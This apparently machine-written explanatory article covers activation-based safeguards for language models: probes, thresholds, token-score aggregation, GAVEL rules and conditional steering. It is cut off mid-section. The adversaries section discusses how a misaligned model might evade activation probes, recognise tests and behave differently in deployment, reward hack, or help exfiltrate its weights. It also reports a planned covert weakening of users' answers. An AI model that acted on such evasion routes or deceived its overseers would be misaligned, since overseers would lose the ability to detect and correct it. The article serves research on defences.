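# Suppressing an AI model's behaviour when an internal feature fires, as a safeguard against adversarial models

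## What is a feature-triggered intervention, and what is it meant to stop?

A feature-triggered intervention is a safeguard for large language models. A detector reads some of the numbers the model computes internally as it runs, and when a chosen signal appears, the safeguard changes or stops the rest of the computation. A typical rule pushes the model towards refusal if the model represents the request as harmful.

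That rule has three parts. The detector scores how strongly the model's internal state represents harm. The threshold is the score above which the rule applies. Together, the detector and threshold form the trigger. The action is what the rule does once triggered, in this case pushing the model towards refusal.

Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, built a programming interface for the open Llama models that lets developers choose the detector, threshold and action separately. One example in its documentation scores how strongly the model's internal activity relates to whales, and makes the model talk like a pirate whenever the score exceeds 0.75. A developer can keep the same detector and threshold but change the action to aborting the reply. The product's launch announcement describes a safety version that detects a pattern typical of jailbreaks (attempts to get round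 a model's safety training) and increases the model's tendency to refuse. Goodfire is describing its own product when it promises a drastic gain in robustness with no loss of performance or speed.

### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the list accumulates information. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to predict the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

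An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, according to *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024). A conversation of a thousand tokens therefore produces about 131 million numbers. These hold much information about what the model is computing, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "opaque to a human reader". A feature is a property of the text or of the model's processing that someone can read off from these numbers.

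The simplest way to read one is with a direction, a fixed vector of the same length as the activation. To get a direction for harmful requests, a researcher runs the model on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

u = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The score of a new activation h is its projection onto u, s = h · u, where u has been scaled to length one. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and u were (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (1, 2) would score 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and an activation of (2, −1) would score 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. With the threshold at 1, the rule would fire on the first but not the second.

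A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled activations. A linear probe is still a direction with an offset, but training picks the direction that best separates the two groups, whereas the recipe above subtracts their averages. Both methods require someone to decide beforehand what to look for and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a few active features from a large dictionary, and people work out afterwards what those features mean. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), who present a system of safety rules over activations in *GAVEL*, note that such a network is expensive to train and that its dictionary is not guaranteed to contain the concept a given policy needs.

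Directions can also change behaviour. Activation steering adds a multiple of some direction v to the activation during the run:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Too small a value may do nothing, and too large a value can make the text incoherent. A triggered intervention puts a switch g in front of the added term:

h′ = h + g(h) · αv, where g(h) = 1 if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here θ is the threshold, u is the direction used for detecting, and v is the direction used for acting, which need not be the same as u. Results in *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) give reason to doubt that the place where a concept is easiest to read is also the best place to intervene. The researchers built steering vectors from different source texts and tested them on three open models. Vectors from the last token of a prompt, just before the model began to answer, produced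 the wanted behaviour 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over answers that plainly displayed the behaviour. A good detector is therefore not evidence on its own that the matching action will work, so each needs its own test.

Some designs separate the decision to intervene from the intervention itself. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a classifier first decides whether a prompt concerns shutting the model down. If it does, the system tries up to five steering strengths and keeps the weakest one that changes the response enough.

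### Two error rates

A trigger can fail by not firing on a harmful case or by firing on a harmless one. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases on which it fires, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it fires. Lowering the threshold for firing can raise both rates but never lowers either, so neither rate means much without the other.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report such a pair in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, for a system at the AI company Anthropic in which the model writes a short safety assessment of each conversation after replying. On the model Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. A stronger classifier decided which conversations counted as potentially harmful, so the 78% measures agreement with that classifier. Suppose that one conversation in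 a thousand is harmful. Out of a million conversations, the system would then flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 93% of its flags would be false alarms.

The rates also depend on the traffic and on what counts as a case. Rozenfeld and colleagues ran one GAVEL detector on two collections of ordinary, harmless conversations, and it fired on 8.8% of one and 0.8% of the other. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a benchmark of software exploitation, its safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, a true positive rate above 99%, but the flag came after 27 turns on average. The trigger would look a good deal worse if counted by turn, which matters for an intervention that is supposed to prevent something.

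### Neighbouring safeguards

Constant steering has an action but no trigger. *GAPS* (2026) describes the conventional method as applying the same vector at every step of generation, whatever the context. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector to a small Qwen model on every input, the model refused a harmless request to name two countries that use the euro. When they added the same vector only when the prompt was harmful, the model answered the question, but it incorrectly listed the European Union as the first country.

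Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, so it can alter behaviour on any input. A triggered intervention leaves the weights unchanged, so the developer can revise a threshold or withdraw a rule without retraining the model. Rozenfeld and colleagues consider this one of the main attractions of their system. However, the protection exists only where somebody runs the model with the rule attached.

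A monitor that only raises an alarm has a trigger but does not change the model's computation. The self-assessments that Zhang and colleagues describe are an example, since the model writes them after it has replied and they include a priority score for human review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions offline monitoring of AI agents inside the company, as well as classifiers on its public models that block prohibited cyber activity in real time. People can review an alarm before acting on it, but by then the reply has already gone out. An intervention can stop the reply from going out, so its false alarms directly affect people who did nothing wrong.

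Developers mitigate this with a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. Anthropic uses one to protect Fable 5 against cyber misuse. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and sends what it flags to a separate language model. The system then decides whether to block based on both their outputs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate more false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than straight to a refusal.

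Developers must also choose what happens after a request is flagged, and Fable 5 shows how much that choice can matter. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request on cybersecurity goes to a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. For requests about building frontier language models, the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), said that safeguards would instead limit the model's effectiveness by methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or light fine-tuning, and that users would not see this happening. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected this to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly, and within about a day of the release the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible, warning that users might meet more false positives while it refined its classifiers.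 The objections were mostly to the action and hardly to the trigger's accuracy, since users can protest a mistaken refusal but may never find out that an answer was quietly weakened.

### Two adversaries

In all of these deployed cases, the suspect is the user. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, separates risks by who has the bad intent. Misuse is when a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, and misalignment is when the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. This definition of misalignment is broad and includes models that don't try to hide what they do. The hardest case it covers is the adversarial model, which pursues goals its overseers would reject and may try to avoid detection.

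AI control refers to safeguards meant to hold even if the model works against them. Shah and colleagues take this approach from computer security, where defenders plan for an untrusted insider.

Dealing with one adversary does not deal with the other, and may make things worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the worry that alignment techniques could enable misuse by making a system follow instructions. The two adversaries can also work together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its weights out of the developer's control.

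The evidence about malicious users is fairly strong. Anthropic reports that testers attacked its cascade for more than 1,700 hours, in 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability. Most of the engineering carries over to an adversarial model, but the true positive rate may not. The time a probe adds to each token and the basic arithmetic of steering are the same whether the user or the model means harm.

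According to Anthropic, a probe works against a user because a dubious request produces patterns in the model's activations that amount to something like "this seems harmful" before the model has composed a reply. The user chooses the words of the prompt but cannot see those patterns and can influence them only indirectly, and the model is not trying to conceal anything. If the model is the adversary, the activations are its own. That does not mean it could control them well enough to avoid triggering the probe, but the original reason for trusting the probe no longer applies, and another is needed.

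Guarding against an adversarial model also changes what the detector must find. The GAVEL rules draw on 23 elements, such as making a threat, payment tools and taxation, and most of them name a topic or a visible act. They are suited to catching a user who wants help with a tax scam. If a user asks for ordinary software and the model deliberately plants a flaw in it, a detector for dangerous subjects would miss this because the request and its topic are harmless. Catching it would require a detector for deception or hostile intent, whose false positive rate can't be inferred from the figures for harmful requests.

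Such a detector is harder to build and test because examples are scarce. Lee and colleagues could generate 4,050 harmful prompts by machine, but nobody has thousands of recordings of models known to be pursuing hidden ends. Researchers therefore work with model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to misbehave. Shah and colleagues propose similar control evaluations, in which a team of testers fine-tunes or prompts a model to attempt a stand-in for real harm, then measures how far it gets. A detector that catches this imitated misbehaviour might still miss a model that really is pursuing hidden ends.

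A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, found signs in its activations that it believed it was being evaluated, even when its text gave no hint of this. Anthropic reports the same kind of unspoken awareness in the model underlying Fable 5. These findings support basing safeguards on activations, since the activations held information that the text did not. But a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in tests and badly in deployment, and a true positive rate measured in the laboratory would then be a poor guide to the rate in deployment.

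Some research concerns a case between the two adversaries. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. These probes look for misconduct by the model, and the user may be innocent, so the work is closer to AI control than detectors of harmful prompts are. Still, a model can cheat without planning against its overseers or trying to keep the cheating out of its activations.

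## How is the trigger built?

Subtracting average activations gives a developer a first direction for detecting harm. To turn it into a working trigger, the developer also has to choose a layer, a threshold, and a rule for combining thousands of token scores into one decision. Nearly all the research on these steps concerns misuse, so the error rates below are about malicious users unless otherwise noted.

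### From examples to a direction

Suppose again that activations have two numbers instead of thousands. The harmful examples average (2, 1) and the harmless ones average (0, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (2, 0). Along this direction, the harmful average scores 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4 and the harmless average scores 0. The obvious first threshold is the midpoint, 2. A new activation of (1.5, 3) scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 = 3, which is above the threshold, so the rule fires. The second number has no effect because both groups have the same average there. Scaling the direction to length one would halve both the scores and the threshold, so every decision would stay the same.

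This method ignores how the examples scatter around their averages. Suppose the harmful examples were (1, 0) and (3, 2), and the harmless ones (−1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are the same as before, but the harmful (1, 0) and the harmless (1, 2) now both score 2, so no threshold can separate them. The direction (1, −1) does separate the two groups, because both harmful examples score 1 along it and both harmless ones score −1.

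A linear probe finds such a direction by training. It computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is the direction, b is the offset, and σ squeezes the result, called the logit, into a number p between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability of harm. Training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, which is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. A harmful example given a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes count much more. The choice of method can change individual decisions. For example, the activation (1.5, 3), which set off the first rule, scores −1.5 along (1, −1) and would not set off a probe with that direction and a threshold of zero.

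Both methods pick up whatever distinguishes the two collections of text, which may not be harm. If all the harmful prompts concern hacking and all the harmless ones concern cooking, the detector may just recognise computer security. Rozenfeld and colleagues give the example of a detector for racist content, trained on a hate speech dataset, that flags harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. The usual remedy is to add harmless texts that closely resemble harmful ones to the harmless collection. Kramár, Engels and colleagues did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) for a detector of cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data included questions about how a famous past breach worked and requests to review code for vulnerabilities, alongside real attack requests and ordinary traffic.

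### Layer and threshold

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token by itself. A detector can read the output of either part, or the residual stream, at any layer. No theory predicts which place works best, so developers try several and compare the results.

The papers differ on which layers to read. On the open model Mistral-7B, Rozenfeld and colleagues got the best results from the middle and later layers, roughly 13 to 26. Detectors that read attention outputs in those layers caught 95.5% of harmful conversations on average, with a false positive rate of 1.0% on ordinary conversations. Detectors that read the MLP's hidden activations caught 82.3%, with a false positive rate of 20.4%. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer from the middle of the model. In *Constitutional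 Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one list. Probes that read fewer layers consistently let more attacks through.

Developers set the threshold on held-out data (examples not used in training) because a probe tends to perform better on its training examples than on new ones. The midpoint between two averages is seldom a sensible choice, since a missed attack and a false alarm rarely matter equally. Developers can instead fix an acceptable false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold at which their probe flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how many attacks it missed.

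Another is to put a price on each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised

(50 × false positive rate on ordinary requests + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

One extra percentage point of false alarms therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. A threshold with 0.2% false alarms and 15% missed attacks would be slightly better than one with 1% and 8%. These weights reflect a judgement about users and attackers, and a different judgement would produce a different trigger, even with the same probe.

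The team also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the held-out data. This typically lowered the final weighted error by 0.003 compared with a middling start, while replacing a plain average over tokens with the best way of combining token scores lowered it by 0.039.

### From token scores to one decision

A probe gives a score s_j to each token j, but the trigger has to decide about a whole prompt or conversation of n tokens. The simplest way to combine the scores is the mean:

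S = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

The mean of the token scores can miss a short harmful passage in a long text. Suppose that 20 harmful tokens score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the trigger fires when the mean is above 0. In a text of 100 tokens, the mean is (100 − 80) / 100 = 0.2, so the trigger fires. In a text of 10,000 tokens with the same harmful passage, the mean is (100 − 9,980) / 10,000, or about −0.99, so the trigger doesn't fire.

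Taking the maximum avoids this:

S = max over j of s_j

With the maximum, the passage scores 5 however much text surrounds it. But a single stray high score is enough to set off the trigger, and a longer text has more chances to produce one. If every harmless token had a one in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would almost always cause one.

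An exponential moving average softens the maximum by requiring some persistence. It keeps a running value, starting from E_0 = 0, and takes the highest value that the running value reaches:

E_j = α s_j + (1 − α) E_(j−1), S = max over j of E_j

With α = 0.5, a single token that scores 8 among tokens that score 0 raises the running value to 4. Three such tokens in a row raise it to 7.

Attention weighting instead lets the probe learn which tokens matter. A small network first turns each activation into a list y_j. One learned vector, v, then gives the token's score and another, q, gives its weight:

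S = Σ_j a_j (v · y_j), where a_j = exp(q · y_j) / Σ_i exp(q · y_i)

A probe can have several such pairs of vectors, called heads, and add up their results. The weights always sum to one, so adding harmless tokens still reduces the share that harmful tokens get. Suppose q · y is 5 for each of the 20 harmful tokens and 0 for the rest. Each harmful token then gets about 148 times as much weight as a harmless one. Together, the 20 get 97% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, but only 0.3% in a text of 900,000.

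MultiMax, a design by Kramár and colleagues, keeps the heads but replaces the weighted average with a maximum for each one:

S = Σ_h max over j of (v_h · y_j)

Each head uses only the score of its highest-scoring token, so the rest of the text cannot dilute it. The researchers also tried a compromise that takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and then the maximum over all windows. They tested these designs on long inputs by placing attack requests within large amounts of computer code. The matching harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

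| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Exponential moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention weighting | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The mean and attention probes fail on long attacks, much as the arithmetic predicts. The paper describes attention as "overtriggering" on long inputs, but in its results the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks. The probes that use a maximum catch nearly all the long attacks but also raise false alarms. A MultiMax probe trained with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The thresholds may explain some of these false alarms, because the researchers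 set them on short texts only and a maximum tends to rise with length. They chose the windowed design for their further experiments.

An attention probe can handle long inputs if its training data contains them. One trained this way missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, about the same as the windowed design. But training it cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the chips' memory. The new designs are mostly a way to avoid that cost. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs arrived at something close to MultiMax without being given it. The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the better ones.

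### Judging text as the model writes it

The Gemini probes classify the user's input. A trigger that can stop an answer halfway must also classify the answer as it is generated, which makes training harder because the labels describe whole conversations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two exchanges that begin with the same harmless passage. Only one goes on to give harmful instructions, so only that one is labelled harmful. Because the shared opening appears once with each label, an ordinary loss applied at every token pushes the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm for the opening, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

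Their first change is to smooth the scores. If z_t is the probe's logit at token t, training uses the average over the last M tokens, with M = 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

One odd token can then no longer condemn a whole conversation. The second change is to weight the loss at each token by how harmful the probe currently rates the text at that point:

L = Σ_t w_t × loss(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k / τ)

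Here y is the label of the whole exchange, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores. The researchers used τ = 1.

Suppose a harmful exchange has only three smoothed logits, −4, −4 and 3, so the probe scores the first two positions as harmless and the last as harmful. A plain average of the three losses is about 2.7, nearly all of it from the first two positions, and training would push their scores up. With the weights, the last position carries 99.8% of the total weight and the loss falls to about 0.06, so the probe is barely penalised for scoring the opening as harmless. If an exchange with the same logits were labelled harmless, the plain average would be about 1.0 and the weighted loss about 3.0, because the weight falls on the one confident false alarm. This weighting suits a trigger that stops the answer, since a single firing blocks everything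 after it.

When the model is running, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window. This requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores. The researchers did not try the moving average in training, so the probe is trained with a slightly different rule from the one used when the model is running.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The most attacks got through with neither smoothing nor weighting, fewer with either one, and the fewest with both. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe fired at any point during the answer, and they acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeed. An attack would count as stopped even if the probe fired after the useful part of the answer had gone out.

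### Detectors without labels

All these probes need labelled examples, and very few exist for models that hide their aims. A detector that didn't need them would be valuable.

A sparse autoencoder is one candidate. If f is its list of feature strengths for an activation h, and ĥ is the activation it rebuilds from that list, training in its basic form minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. The training uses no labels. A developer who finds a feature that seems to represent the behaviour of concern can use f_i > θ as the trigger. *i am the golden gate bridge*, a commentary on the dictionary that Anthropic built for its model Claude 3 Sonnet, points out that a developer has to train the dictionary only once per model and can then search it with little effort, even for things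 nobody thought of beforehand. The dictionary may still lack the feature the developer wants.

The trigger can also be a single neuron, which needs no training because it is already part of the model. Each neuron in an MLP computes one number, and the layer adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Researchers turned away from neurons mainly because one neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, but several results from 2026 support using them again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the ones sparse autoencoders learn. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) concluded in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are predictable and have concise descriptions.

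A neuron that helps explain a model's behaviour can still make a poor trigger. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that fires both on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron adds the name "John" to the residual stream, so its role is easy to interpret, but a trigger that used it to detect password cracking would also fire on discussions of the Gospel. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

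Methods that train without labels still need labelled examples afterwards to set the threshold and to measure a feature's true positive rate, which requires known cases of the behaviour. For an adversarial model, these methods make it easier to propose a detector, but checking it remains about as hard as before.

### Rules over several detectors

GAVEL, the system by Rozenfeld and colleagues, labels the parts of a behaviour. The researchers trained one detector for all the parts and wrote logical rules to combine them, rather than training a separate detector on examples of a whole behaviour such as phishing. They were inspired by computer security, where defenders have long shared readable detection rules.

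The trigger's parts are the 23 elements mentioned earlier, which the researchers call cognitive elements. Some are instructions to the user, such as to click on something or send money. Others are tasks the model is carrying out (creating content, building trust), ways of behaving (threatening, flattering, posing as a human) or topics such as taxation and personal information. For each element, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write short texts that express it, which they call excitation data, and they trained on 300 texts per element. When the monitored model simply read these texts, its activations matched the element only weakly. The researchers got more accurate results by asking it to revise each text while thinking about the named element, and recording activations from the tokens it generated. This also worked better than asking it only to revise the text. In real use nobody tells the model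 to think about threats, so the method depends on similar activations appearing without that instruction.

The detector is a small recurrent network that reads tokens in order and keeps a running memory. It processes five tokens at a time and produces 23 separate probabilities, which need not add up to one, so it can detect several elements at once. Every training example had only one element, but 54% of the malicious conversations that GAVEL detected had tokens on which several elements were active together.

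The system then records which elements have appeared in a window of the last N tokens:

present_t(c) = 1 if the probability of element c exceeded its threshold at any token in the window, and 0 otherwise

In most of the experiments the window covered the whole conversation. That amounts to taking a maximum over tokens separately for each element, so a long conversation has more chances to collect the elements a rule needs. Rules combine the elements with AND, OR and NOT. The one for phishing is:

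refuse if Create Content AND (Click/Enter OR Provide/Give OR Personal Information)

Suppose a user asks for an email that poses as a message from a bank. Create Content becomes active as the model starts to draft, but the rule doesn't fire until the draft tells the recipient to follow a link, which activates Click/Enter too. A reply that only tells the user which menu to click would normally pass because it wouldn't activate Create Content. As written, though, the rule has no condition for dishonesty, so it also covers a newsletter that asks readers to click to register for a picnic.

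A developer who wants an adjustable threshold can replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. For a rule that needs k elements together, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

S = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_k)^(1/k)

One missing element is enough to lower a rule's score sharply. Two elements at 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.85. If the second drops to 0.05, the score drops to 0.21, whereas an ordinary average would still be 0.48.

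For the test, GPT-4.1 wrote conversations in nine categories of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and romance scams. Each category had 150 harmful conversations, 50 of them used to set thresholds, and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL caught between 86% of the harmful conversations (tax scams) and 100% (romance scams and anti-LGBTQ content). In the main results, its false positive rate was between 0% and 2% in every category. The researchers also trained a classifier on the same kind of activations, with whole misuse categories as labels. Its false positive rate averaged 7% and reached 35% on phishing, which supports building the trigger from smaller parts.

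The very low false positive rates deserve some caution. For online shopping scams, the paper reports 0% in its main comparison, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in a comparison of places to read activations. The 8.8% rate on ordinary conversations, mentioned earlier, is far higher than the main rates on harmless conversations written to resemble misuse. Those harmless conversations came from the same generator as the harmful ones, and real traffic is messier.

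The comparison with older methods also needs care. The detector from Lee and colleagues' conditional steering had a false positive rate of 60% in this test, but it was designed for single prompts and here received long dialogues flattened into one string. On tax scams, it scored the harmless conversation higher than the harmful one in about 92% of pairs, which suggests that its direction represented something other than harm.

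Using only English excitation data, GAVEL caught 86% to 98% of harmful conversations in Spanish and Mandarin across four categories, with false positive rates of at most 2%. The same texts and rules also worked for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, although a developer must collect fresh activations and train a new detector for each model. When an automated tool wrote the elements, rules and training texts from a plain description, detection rates on outside datasets were between 76% and 98%, but the paper gives no false positive rates for that test. Running the detector added 0.21 milliseconds per token to Mistral-7B's 31.8, an increase of less than 1%.

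One experiment comes closer to misconduct by the model. The researchers had a language model covertly promote a medical service while pretending to give unbiased advice. GAVEL caught 73% of these conversations with a false positive rate of 1%. Its rule required the topic of healthcare, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role-playing. A medical conversation with promotion and trust-building would satisfy this rule without any sign of deception, so the 73% doesn't measure how well GAVEL detects deceit. The model was also following instructions rather than hiding an aim of its own.

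A GAVEL rule can specify an action as well as a condition. The action can be to stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared one, or steer its activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only whether the rules fired, not the actions, reasoning that such methods are well established and would work with GAVEL unchanged.

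## What happens when the trigger fires, and does it work?

A safeguard prevents harm only if the trigger fires and the action then works, so the action needs testing too. If the trigger fires on 90% of harmful cases and the action works in half of those, the safeguard prevents 45% of harmful cases. Stopping the model works almost by definition, but steering can fail. In one experiment, steering changed only 2% of the answers that needed changing after the trigger had correctly fired.

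### The available actions

Most research on triggered interventions uses the addition described earlier, h′ = h + αv. With a negative α, it pushes the activation away from whatever v represents. Two other actions change only the part of the activation that lies along v. With v scaled to length one, removing that component means

h′ = h − (h · v)v

and capping it at a limit τ means

h′ = h − max(h · v − τ, 0)v

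Suppose h is (3, 4, 0) and v is (0, 1, 0), so the projection h · v is 4. Removal subtracts 4 × (0, 1, 0) and gives (3, 0, 0). A cap of 1 subtracts only the excess of 3 and gives (3, 1, 0). The actions differ more when an activation has little of the component to begin with, or a negative amount:

| Action | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 0.5, 0) | (3, −2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add −2v | (3, 2, 0) | (3, −1.5, 0) | (3, −4, 0) |
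| Remove the component | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Cap at 1 | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 0.5, 0) | (3, −2, 0) |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, including those that were already low. Removal raises the last activation from −2 to 0, which would be the wrong direction if negative values represented the opposite of harm. The cap changes only the first activation. It needs no separate trigger, because the limit τ determines both when the cap applies and how far it moves the activation. An activation 0.01 over the limit moves by only 0.01, whereas a switched vector is applied at full strength as soon as the score crosses the threshold. A false alarm that barely crosses the threshold should therefore do less damage under a cap.

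A developer can also act on a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which computes its feature strengths f and the rebuilt activation ĥ as follows:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. To control feature i, the developer sets f_i to a chosen value c, which is known as clamping. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the activation rebuilt from the clamped list then goes to the next part of the model. This introduces an error even when clamping changes nothing, because ĥ only approximates h. Keeping the original activation and adding just the difference avoids that error:

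h′ = h + (c − f_i)d_i

Here d_i is the feature's direction. Setting c to 0 switches the feature off, and has no effect if the feature was already off.

Switching off a feature (clamping it to zero) and removing the component along its direction can give different results. Suppose feature A has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and feature B has (0, 1, 0). The autoencoder can rebuild (3, 4, 0) exactly with A at strength 5 and B at 0. Switching off B then changes nothing, while removing the component along B's direction gives (3, 0, 0). Switching off the feature is more selective here, but only if the autoencoder has correctly attributed the 4 to A.

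The remaining actions leave the activations alone. The system can stop the model, or it can discard the model's reply y and send a fixed reply r:

y′ = r if g = 1, and y otherwise

These actions don't depend on how the model reacts to an altered activation, so they work whenever the trigger fires in time. Steering lets the model keep running, and it might then finish the task more safely. A developer who wants that benefit has to show that steering has the intended effect.

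### Conditional activation steering

The explicit switch in front of a steering vector comes from conditional activation steering, or CAST, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024. CAST uses one vector, c, to detect a kind of prompt and another, v, to change the behaviour. The gate compares the activation with its own projection onto c:

score = cos(h, p), where p = ((h · c) / (c · c)) c

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. If h is (3, 4, 0) and c is (0, 1, 0), then p is (0, 4, 0) and the score is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8. Doubling h would double its projection but leave the cosine at 0.8, so the gate responds to the activation's direction, not its length. In practice, the researchers also squash the numbers in p with a tanh function, which they found made the gate more predictable.

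They obtained c by centring the activations from harmful and harmless prompts and taking the direction along which these varied most. An automated search then chose the layer, the threshold, and whether to fire above or below it. On Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the best rule fired when the score at layer 7 was below 0.048. Harmful prompts therefore aligned less with the "harmful" vector at that layer than harmless ones did, so it is safer to treat c as a direction that separated the two sets of prompts than as a measure of harm.

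To build the behaviour vector v, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". This gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over the openings only, so v captures what the model computes as it begins to refuse. They chose the strength and the layers for v by hand.

Once the gate has opened, CAST adds v at every later step of the reply. If g_j is the gate's decision at step j, the switch at step t is

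G_t = max of g_1, g_2, …, g_t

This keeps the model from starting to refuse and then drifting back to the request. But a single false alarm also affects everything the model writes afterwards.

The researchers tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to build it. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused with and without the rule.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
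|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Llama 2 13B, whose developer had trained it to refuse, refused 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. CAST therefore brought weakly protected models to about the level of a well-protected one without retraining. These figures combine both stages of the safeguard, so they don't show why Hermes still answered 16.7% of harmful prompts. In each case, the gate may have missed the prompt, or the push may have been too weak.

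The adversary in this test is a user who openly asks for something harmful. The researchers built the condition vector from prompts in the same 45 categories of harm as the test, and they took the harmless prompts for both building and testing from one collection of everyday instructions. A later comparison suggests that results could be quite different for requests that resemble neither the harmful nor the harmless prompts.

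The researchers also reversed CAST's comparison to make a model refuse everything except health questions. Because a rule of this kind refuses whatever doesn't match the permitted category, it extended to subjects they hadn't used to build it, including gambling and malware. This could be useful when a developer can't list every harm in advance. Such rules worked better when the permitted category was easy to tell apart from other subjects. Hate speech, one of the test cases, was easier to separate than legal opinions. Combining rules that added refusal for some subjects with rules that suppressed it for others often weakened the refusals.

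### Adapting the push to the activation

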